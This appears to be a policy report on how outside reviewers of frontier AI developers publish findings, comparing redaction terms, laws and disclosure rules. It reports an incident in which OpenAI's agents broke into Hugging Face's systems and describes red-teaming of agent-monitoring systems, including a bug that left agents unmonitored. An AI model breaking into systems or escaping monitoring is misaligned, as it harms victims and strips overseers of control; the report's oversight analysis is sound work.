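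Under the same agreements, until a company approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether more than four companies started. If, hypothetically, six had started and the two with the worst private reports had left, the published report would describe only the four best, and readers might still take it to represent the industry.

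METR's ordinary secrecy would make such an exit hard to notice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. Information about unreleased models, including which developer METR is working with, is among the most restricted. Only the researchers directly involved know it, and they use codenames.

Companies in the four-company exercise could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It let companies remove some interesting supporting material without a note in the text.

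METR said it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also said it had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It explained that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. A reader commenting on METR's newsletter concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

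METR's admission is some of the best available evidence for the prediction that reviewers soften what they write for the public. METR did so to protect its access, a slightly different reason from the one INPO's officials had in mind. PCAOB inspectors have less reason to worry about access, because they can enter an audit firm whether or not it liked their last report. It is also unclear whether METR was blunter in the four private reports, which only the companies could confirm.

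### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They opened by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

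A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation objected to the word "independent" in its title, arguing that OpenAI had broad editorial control because it could redact the text and could refuse future access if it disliked the result. The investigators partly answer the point about redaction by explaining at the start how OpenAI used that power. But readers cannot tell from this explanation whether the investigators left anything out of their own draft because they hoped to be invited back, and METR had conceded in May that such considerations affected its choices.

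The other review overlapped with the first and had stricter terms. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehavior, with access to internal code and documents and to about a dozen technical staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

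According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, as agreed, and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Most of the 61 pages can be kept private for a good reason: a detailed account of a monitoring system's gaps could help someone evade it, just as a notice about a utility's firewall could help a hacker. But that reason applies to technical detail, and does not explain why the reviewers could not say whether OpenAI had removed something, or whether the missing part would have changed a reader's view of the rest.

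OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. Under the PCAOB's rule, a favorable statement about a repair comes from the Board after its staff have looked at the evidence, whereas here it came only from the company.

### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

The sharpest dispute so far is over METR's November 5, 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The speedup matters for safety because improving models faster leaves less time to prepare for what they can do.

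Over about eleven weeks, METR studied internal benchmark scores, computing power figures, staff surveys and company forecasts, and held about 15 interviews. It submitted a roughly 100-page report to Anthropic. Its main public conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

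Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by reporting that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

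The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the unredacted parts of the report. They show that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, was not the cause. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to this acceleration for the next 12 months is also public, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. That is a large loss, because the claim is the most alarming in the report and the hardest for an outsider to check.

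#### Anthropic's reasons

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be wrong because the information was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

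The second reason goes beyond an ordinary trade-secret claim because the harm it describes would fall on the public. But it also justifies the same redactions a company would want for purely commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so investors would also have had a use for the figures.

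NERC's staff had similarly argued that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when someone combines them. In both cases, the party that holds the information judges the danger, and critics cannot see the evidence they would need to dispute that judgment.

#### The replies

METR said that the redactions left the public relying on its judgment "more than we consider ideal." The agreement let METR describe the redactions but not contest them.

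*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) focuses on an earlier document, an August report in which Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version, whose central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

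The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close to two the estimate was. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which it could judge only because it had read both versions. An outside reviewer with access and a limited right to speak thus added information that the company's own publications lacked.

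Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise be no report. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version and, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, subpoena Anthropic if necessary. A private contract does not protect a report from subpoena, as the NRC conceded about INPO's reports in the 1980s.

METR's staff could also comment publicly on Anthropic's promises. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy.

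### The embedded-evaluator pledges

McCandlish said the November report was separate from a promise Anthropic made in September. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and advocated embedding external evaluators in the leading companies. He named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

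ETV Bharat's account of the two pledges covers access and mentions no promise to publish. Access and permission to publish are separate. An evaluator with the same access as a company's staff might not be allowed to publish anything it learns, while an outsider with only the public model can publish whatever it finds.

OpenAI's first agreements since then do cover publication, at least in part. It signed them on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Thezvi, sets out the terms that OpenAI and the four organizations have announced.

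Apollo Research's publication terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under human control, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot.

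Another clause restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the test records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The clause protects OpenAI against gossip and mistakes, but it could also make engineers wary of talking. To ask for the attestation, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what the engineer had said, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the engineer. The nuclear mechanic faced the same risk from a supervisor who read INPO's report.

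The other three agreements give the public less, or leave more unsettled:

- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. The two sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns along the way.
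- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Thezvi welcomed the agreements and called all four organizations good choices, but argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, called the agreements a reasonable first step.

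Three former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation were more critical, saying that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there, and asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed the three, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. They may hold a grievance, but they know the arrangements from inside. Thezvi pointed out that the dismissals could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. If he is right, a promise not to publish what staff say would do little to reassure them, because they would still have reason to fear their employer.

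### The White House accord

OpenAI presented the November agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary, one-page document on September 29, 2026.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly. An independent committee of the board oversees all three layers and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

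Neither this summary nor Kumari's longer account in *US AI accord* mentions a duty to publish the auditor's findings or give them to a regulator. In both accounts, the auditor's regular reports go no further than the board. INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom took more than two and a half years to reach a board committee, so sending reports to the board from the start is an improvement. But the accord gives no role to rival companies and insurers, which put pressure on nuclear utilities, or to the people a dangerous model might harm. The public can read an auditor's findings only if the contract between the auditor and the company allows it.

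The accord also limits what the auditor examines. The company measures what its own models can do, and the auditor judges whether the company's controls and monitoring work. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company whose model has a very dangerous capability, provided the company had noticed the capability and its controls were working.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, thinks the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her example is fair. A company could hire an evaluator for a narrow review and get a favorable report, which its customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Publishing only a verdict could mislead people more than publishing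 nothing. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings.

The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could discuss disclosure at those meetings. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

### What the law requires

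The statutes mostly put the duty to publish on the developer and do not regulate the reviewer's own report. The clearest example is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part. They do not have to publish the evaluators' reports.

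SB 53 has a redaction rule that resembles the one METR negotiated. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, even the reviewers could not independently explain what was left out. Companies send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The public is therefore entitled to the least information about internal models, which were the subject of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

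Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Illinois went further with SB 315. Crowell & Moring single out its safety audits among recent state laws, which mostly cover transparency plans and incident reports. They also mention new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, the subject of SB 813 and AB 1405. Those measures address Desai's complaint about who is qualified to audit. A state can regulate auditors strictly and still not let the public read their audits, just as Congress let the PCAOB publish only part of its inspection reports. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also include independent third-party evaluation.

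The European Union relies more on a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent external evaluators. They publish a summarized version of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. This resembles the 2019 proposal for NERC's cybersecurity notices, which would have given the regulator everything and the public a short version. Under the EU code, however, the company writes the short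 version and largely judges whether the public needs one.

### The developers' private exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the AI industry has to INPO's circulation of event reports. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. A company that discovers a way around its own safeguards can warn the others before an attacker tries the same method on them, much as INPO warned every utility about badly adjusted valves.

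But the exchange covers only that part of INPO's work. Developers share what they have found themselves. INPO also sends its own teams to look, but the exchange has no inspectors who would notice if a developer missed a dangerous capability or preferred not to mention it. Because the exchange is private, outsiders also cannot see how often members use it.

The Frontier Model Forum expects outside reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements and recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. It says the field still needs to develop protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information. So an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability in one company's model currently has no standard way to tell the other companies.

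### The terms compared

Only the four-company report explicitly mentions a silent exit. A company that has announced a review, as OpenAI did in November, would find it hard to withdraw unnoticed.

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | May the reviewer disclose redactions? | Can the firm leave unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's printed terms for testers (2025) | OpenAI approves the text in writing | The excerpts give no such right | Not addressed |
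| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (2026) | METR publishes its reviews; Anthropic redacts its own reports | Yes; METR commented on redactions in the sabotage report | Not addressed |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR, but each company approves the release of its non-public information | Yes, though METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | Yes, until it approves any release |
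| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI (August 2026) | OpenAI could redact | Yes; the report opens with a statement about them | Not addressed |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI (October 2026) | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Not independently | Not addressed |
| METR's report on Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Not addressed |
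| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Apollo publishes; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | Unlikely, since both announced it |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The auditor reports to a board committee; published summaries mention no duty to publish | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |

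## Which disclosure rule would suit findings on dangerous AI capabilities

Contracts between AI developers and outside reviewers mostly treat the reviewer's findings as one body of confidential information. But disclosing the conclusion that a model could help someone build a weapon carries different risks from disclosing a record of the test that showed it, and an official who needs the conclusion may not need the record. A disclosure rule has to handle at least five kinds of finding.

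### Five kinds of finding

If a reviewer concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of capability at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards, the developer needs to know before it lets more people use the model. Officials who prepare for epidemics or cyberattacks need to know soon afterwards, since defenses take time to build. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a company that learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons must tell biosecurity experts and officials immediately.

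Publishing only the conclusion gives an attacker little help, beyond showing which model is worth stealing or tricking. It may do more damage by discouraging tests. If announcing that a model has crossed a danger threshold brings delays and political trouble, a developer can avoid both by testing less thoroughly.

The reviewer also learns how to bring the capability out, which testers call elicitation. A model that seems harmless in ordinary use may do much better on dangerous tasks after further training or without its usual refusals, so the record of a good test partly serves as instructions for drawing out the capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warned in January that evaluators with deep access can learn about harmful capabilities and ways around safeguards, and that this information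 would help adversaries if it leaked. Rival developers might also benefit, because a technique that improves performance on dangerous tasks may improve it on ordinary ones. Few people need this record beyond the developer's safety staff and perhaps other secure testing teams that want to check the result.

Yet readers who know nothing about the method cannot judge the conclusion. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a document from Canada's industry department, evaluators need to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits its purpose. Participants at a meeting written up by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, worried that openness about methods could help others replicate concerning capabilities, and they left open what evaluators should share. STREAM, a standard that METR (2025) helped to write, is one attempt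 at a compromise. It lists what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and in late 2025 it focused on chemical and biological weapons.

A weak safeguard is more like the faults that INPO and the PCAOB look for, because the developer can repair it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Publishing such a weakness before it is repaired helps attackers, while publishing it afterwards mostly helps other developers whose systems share the fault.

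Reviewers' published findings need to distinguish a model's capabilities from its safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has a good filter. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that companies test models before and after adding safeguards and report both results.

A reviewer may also find that the developer broke its own safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried in the Transformer article that companies would probably break these policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, point out that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

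When a company breaches its safety framework, its board and any regulator need to hear first, and the public has a claim to know because the company made its commitments publicly. Rivals also have a stake, because one company's lapse can loosen another's limits. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released. Publishing a breach seldom helps attackers unless the company skipped a security measure. But it may weaken the frameworks, because a company that expects public criticism for missing its own targets has a reason to set lower ones. INPO's officials made the same argument about nuclear plants.

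Incidents call for the fastest warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first trouble before OpenAI realized its own models had broken into Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later said the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Those platforms needed a warning within hours.

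METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for the causes. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts. Publishing too much too soon can put victims at risk, because their systems may still have the weakness that let the agents in.

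| Finding | Who needs it first | How soon | Main harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold crossed | The developer, then officials who prepare defenses | Days | Developers may test less |
| Elicitation method | The developer and a few secure testing teams | Weeks | Direct help to attackers and rival developers |
| Weak safeguard | The developer, then others with similar safeguards | Hours to days | Help to attackers until the repair |
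| Broken safety framework | The board and any regulator, then the public | Weeks, or days if the model is in use | Vaguer promises in future |
| Incident | The victims and law enforcement | Hours | Repeat attacks and exposure of the victims |

The time limits are judgments, and a finding can belong in several rows at once.

### How AI differs from the older industries

FINRA can describe bad practices without identifying the firms responsible because it oversees more than 3,300 of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so readers could often work out which one an anonymous report describes from its date or the product. An industry-wide summary like FINRA's would therefore do little to keep AI developers anonymous. But naming an AI developer would also help attackers less than naming a utility with poor cybersecurity. The utility's name lets a hacker pick one target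 out of more than a thousand, while anyone who wants to misuse a leading AI model already knows which ones to try.

AI models also change faster than power plants. Charnock and colleagues noted in their January paper that a model may change so much during a test of 20 business days that the version evaluated no longer matches the one released. The PCAOB's twelve-month repair period could outlast a model's useful life.

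Publicity puts less pressure on AI developers than on companies in other industries, because the people at risk from dangerous capabilities are mostly outsiders. Customers can leave a bad broker, and workers can leave a dangerous factory, but someone who catches an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped make it. It therefore matters more that findings reach people who can prepare defenses or order repairs than that they reach customers.

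Most AI developers admit reviewers voluntarily, whereas an audit firm must admit the PCAOB. A developer that dislikes a disclosure rule can decline the review, or invite reviewers only when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues list this selection effect among the drawbacks of reviews held at the developer's discretion. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly pledged to host evaluators, which makes a flat refusal more embarrassing, but they still have plenty of room to bargain over terms.

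### Testing four rules

Full confidentiality, INPO's rule for plant evaluations, suits elicitation methods well. Besides the argument that confidentiality encourages candor, Homewood and colleagues suggest that attackers are less likely to target reviewers if nobody knows who they are. METR (2026), for example, disclosed that attackers had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems in early May, apparently for money and possibly in search of access to frontier models. Such attacks also limit the protection that secrecy offers, since attackers could steal a confidential file from the computers of anyone who holds it.

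Confidentiality fails for crossed thresholds and incidents because it keeps the findings from people who could use them to protect themselves. INPO's secrecy is easier to defend because utilities must report serious hazards to the NRC anyway. The new state AI laws give regulators incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, which is much less than an NRC resident inspector sees at a nuclear plant.

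Full publication, FINRA's rule for disciplinary cases, would let the public read everything. It suits findings that a developer broke its framework, because the details show how serious the lapse was and are of little use to attackers. It would be reckless for findings that describe elicitation methods or unrepaired safeguards. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want detailed public reports so that readers can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, would let developers redact sensitive information.

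A reviewer could instead publish the developer's name and the conclusion without technical detail, as FERC and NERC staff proposed for the grid in 2019. This works best for a crossed threshold, since officials and the public can act on the conclusion without knowing how to reproduce the finding. But readers must trust the reviewer, and a short conclusion can mislead. Charnock and colleagues reported in a January paper that external evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they argue that short tests often catch only obvious problems. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. "No threshold crossed" is therefore a weak claim after a week of testing, and the reviewer should publish the time and access it had alongside the verdict.

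The rule works less well when the finding is a weak safeguard. The public learns that a fault exists but not whether the developer has fixed it, and other developers learn too little to check their own systems. The rule also fails the victims of an incident, who need to know exactly what the agents reached.

Conditional publication with a deadline suits findings about safeguards, because a developer can fix a filter and a reviewer can test the fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend repair periods and later assess whether the developer has dealt with the problem. An evaluator who works inside the company all year could judge a repair much faster than the PCAOB, which has taken up to three years.

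Applying the auditing rule to AI unchanged, however, would harm people other than the developer at fault. When an audit firm fails to act on a criticism, the PCAOB publishes it, which helps protect investors. If a reviewer published the details of a weak AI safeguard when the deadline passed, attackers would get them before the weakness was fixed. As a penalty, the reviewer should publish the fact that the developer missed the deadline, but withhold the technical details until the weakness is fixed.

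A deadline does not suit the other findings. A developer can reverse a crossed threshold only by removing the ability or the model, and the victims of an incident need a warning whether or not the developer has fixed the cause. A developer that broke its framework by releasing a model too early could add the missing safeguard before the deadline, and the public would never learn about the breach.

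No single rule suits all five kinds of finding, so the reviewer could split its report and apply a different rule to each part. It could publish its conclusion that a model crossed a threshold, keep elicitation methods confidential, disclose weak safeguards after a deadline for fixing them, publish framework breaches in full, and release incident reports in stages. The reviewer and the developer would then disagree about how to classify some findings. A developer that skipped a required safeguard, for example, would prefer to call this a weak safeguard, which it could fix quietly, even though it is also a framework breach. The reviewer would have to decide, or at least have the right to publish the disagreement.

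### What researchers and developers have proposed

The published proposals differ mainly in how much the public should receive by default. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues set out three options for reviews of whether a company follows its framework. Under the least demanding, the company would only acknowledge that a review took place. Under the middle option, it would publish the overall result and give a summary to customers, industry bodies and government. Even under the most demanding, the public would get only a summary, while those groups would get a fuller version under confidentiality agreements.

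Homewood and colleagues found precedents for disclosing only that a review took place. Technology companies advertise security certificates but share the audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential, though a plant may say that it was reviewed. Homewood and colleagues concede that such an announcement gives outsiders very little assurance and may leave the company with no reason to fix what the reviewer found.

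By September 2026, Charnock and colleagues were asking for much more from evaluators who work inside a developer. They recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, which matches the default schedule for reports on internal AI use under California's SB 53. Each report would cover evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a response, with a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation, so that outsiders could scrutinize both the findings and the response.

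The evaluator would keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues compare this to the limits proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who would let the developer remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. These categories are broad, and Anthropic justified its redactions in METR's November report partly on commercial grounds. A ban on hiding unfavorable findings may therefore change little when the evidence for them is also commercially valuable.

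Developers generally want to disclose less, and a disclosure rule should treat their reasons separately. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because it expected the text to directly increase the risk of misuse, and some because it would reveal commercially sensitive information. Text that could help someone build a weapon may need to stay secret for good. Commercial secrets lose value as models age, so a contract could let commercial redactions lapse after a year or two. Anthropic later argued that details of its research speedup would help rivals go faster. That reason falls between the other two, but it should also weaken as rivals catch up.

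Charnock and colleagues warn that once a developer has shared board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports, a court or agency may be able to compel their disclosure, which could make developers reluctant to share them. Homewood and colleagues suspect that companies would censor themselves if detailed results went to bodies close to a regulator.

These papers share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. None of them reports a test comparing different disclosure rules. Their case for quarterly reports is based on experience from other industries and two short engagements, METR's at Anthropic and the six-day Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI.

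### An invented case

Suppose an outside reviewer tests an unreleased model at a developer called Larch and delivers a report with three findings on day 0. The model has crossed Larch's threshold for help with biological weapons. The filter that should block such requests fails in some conversations. Larch also let its whole staff use the model before the filter was ready, which its framework forbids. Larch restricts staff access on day 20, releases the model on day 60 with a partly repaired filter, and finishes the repair on day 200.

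The table shows who would know what under each rule, assuming that Larch gets 30 days to correct errors before anything becomes public, and 90 days to repair faults under the conditional rule.

| Rule | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Larch knows everything | No change | No change | No change |
| Full publication | Larch knows everything | Everyone knows everything, including how to get past the filter | No change | No change |
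| Name and conclusion | Larch knows everything | The public knows all three conclusions | No change | The public still does not know about the repair |
| Conditional publication | Larch knows everything | No change | The public knows that Larch missed a deadline on a safeguard | The public can read an outline of the repaired fault |
| Split report | Larch knows everything; a government agency hears the conclusions within two days | The public knows about the threshold and the broken framework | Larch's board and the agency know that the filter is still weak; the public knows that one repair is overdue | The public can read an outline of the repaired fault; the test method stays private |

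Full publication does the most harm here, because attackers could read about the weakness a month before the release and exploit it for 140 days after the release, until Larch finished the repair.

Conditional publication leaves two gaps. The public never learns that Larch broke its framework, because Larch stopped doing so on day 20, and nobody outside learns about the threshold, because there is nothing to repair. If Larch had the PCAOB's twelve months to fix problems, its repair on day 200 would be in time and the public would learn nothing, even though customers had used the model with a weak filter for more than four months.

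With a split report, the agency knows about the threshold and the filter almost two months before the release. It could ask Larch to wait, although Larch could refuse under a voluntary arrangement. Other developers could get a confidential warning about the type of fault, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

The split report also has drawbacks. On day 2 the agency receives conclusions before Larch has had time to correct them, and a mistaken alarm might be hard to withdraw. On day 90 attackers can read that Larch has an overdue repair and may look for the unrepaired flaw. A vague notice limits the damage but gives customers less information.

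### Minimum terms that several rules could share

Some terms would improve almost any of these rules, and developers might accept them before they agree on how much to publish.

#### No silent exit

If developers can withdraw from a review without the public knowing, the public sees only the reviews that went well enough to finish. Charnock and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which a developer could block publication of the findings but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. They note that this might draw in reluctant developers, but they recommend guarantees that developers cannot block the findings.

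A developer may object that a public exit looks like an admission of guilt, even if it left over cost or a security problem. The simplest answer is for both sides to announce the review when it starts, with its scope and expected end, and for each to be free to explain an early exit. This could reveal the existence of an unreleased model, but the notice could name the company and the subject of the review without naming the model. Some developers will still refuse to begin a review on these terms, and the public will then learn nothing about them.

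#### A note when redactions matter

The reviewer should be able to state whether the redacted text matters to its conclusions, since such a statement reveals nothing technical. A usable model is METR's statement at the start of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions."

When redactions do matter, the note is harder to write, as METR found with its November report on Anthropic. Developers may also complain that a vague note will make readers imagine the worst. The reviewer could reduce both problems by giving the reason for each important redaction, such as misuse or commercial sensitivity, without describing the content. But a developer can present a commercial secret as a misuse risk, and outsiders could not tell. Someone with clearance, such as a government lawyer or a second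 evaluator, would have to check a sample of the redactions.

#### Prompt notice to government

Crossed thresholds and serious incidents affect people whom neither the developer nor the reviewer represents, so a government agency should be told within days. Charnock and colleagues would start within the developer. A named senior employee would answer for the response, the board or a similar body would receive serious or unresolved concerns, and a government agency would be told only about exceptional cases. They leave the government step for a later stage because it may be hard to set up while reviews are voluntary. A slow route through the board would not suit a capability that officials must prepare for, and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom shows how long a board can remain uninformed.

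The strongest objection to notifying the government is that developers would look less hard for problems if every discovery had to be reported. Officials could also leak the notice or use it for political ends, and a small agency might not understand it. Limiting the notice to the conclusion and the reason for urgency would reduce what a leak could reveal. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would probably let the government keep a voluntary notice from the public. The developer and the reviewer would need to agree beforehand on what triggers a notice and which agency receives it, because they are unlikely to agree on either during an emergency.

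#### Protection for staff who speak

Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, according to research cited by Homewood and colleagues. They also censor themselves or move delicate conversations to channels reviewers cannot see. Since employees may fear their employer more than press coverage, the contract must forbid retaliation, and the reviewer must keep the source of a remark from both the company and the public.

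Reviewers need protection too. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to shield evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and to let them report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organization.

Developers can reasonably fear that staff will pass on trade secrets or settle scores, and Charnock and colleagues admit that it is hard to define what evaluators may report. Requiring evidence before publication, as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does, deals with false accusations. If an engineer complains about one team, a reviewer could get that evidence without exposing the engineer by requesting the test records of several teams, including that one.
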